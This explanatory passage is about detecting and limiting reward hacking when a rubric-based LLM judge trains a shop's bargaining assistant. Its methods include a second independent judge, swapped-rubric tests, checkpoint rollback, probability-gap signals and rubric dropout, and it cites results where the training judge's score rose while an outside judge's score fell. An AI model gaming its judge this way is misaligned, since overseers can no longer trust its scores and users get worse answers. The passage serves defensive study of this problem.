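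To test the judge with a swapped user, the owner gives it a hard bargainer's rubric and has it choose from the same candidates. It should pick deals near $870. If it still picks the same deals, either the rubric isn't affecting its choices or the candidates are all alike, as in the experiment with swapped parameters. The owner can find out which by having the judge choose from the untrained policy's candidates, which should vary more in price. The owner can also train a second assistant briefly on the bargainer's rubric. If both assistants learn to bargain the same way, the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the user is determining what they learn.

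Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, had a stronger model from another developer score the policy every 20 steps. On medical questions, the score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. This divergence is the warning sign, because a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The size of the gap means little, since one judge may simply be stricter.

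The second judge needs the owner's rubric. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that the apparent value of personalisation depends strongly on whether the evaluator has information about the user. The second judge must also be a different model from the one that supplied the reward. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) reports gains of 9% to 12% over the best alternatives, but the same model with the same kind of rubric provided both the training reward and the test score, so the result doesn't show whether the answers were better or just suited that judge. Two different judges can still share the same default preferences, so the second judge doesn't replace the owner's labels.

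The owner saves a copy of the policy at each check, stops training when departure accuracy on fresh pairs falls, and goes back to the last good copy. A fall from 80% to 55% could be noise with 20 departure items at each check, but is fairly clear with 40. If half the pairs are departures, getting 40 means labelling 80 pairs, which takes 20 minutes at 15 seconds each. With fewer labels, the owner can wait for a second sign before stopping, such as a fall in the second judge's score.

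Owners who can read the policy's output probabilities have a cheaper signal. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three stronger models scored the policy highest, while the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. But this signal depends on how the policy interprets the rubric, so it could miss a misreading that the policy and the judge share.

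Changing the reward can also slow exploitation. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. On science questions, this reduced the fall in the second judge's score from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. The method wouldn't help the shop owner, because it always keeps at least three criteria and the owner's rubric has only three or four. And dropping the price rule, even for one step, would reward the assistant for a friendly deal at any price.
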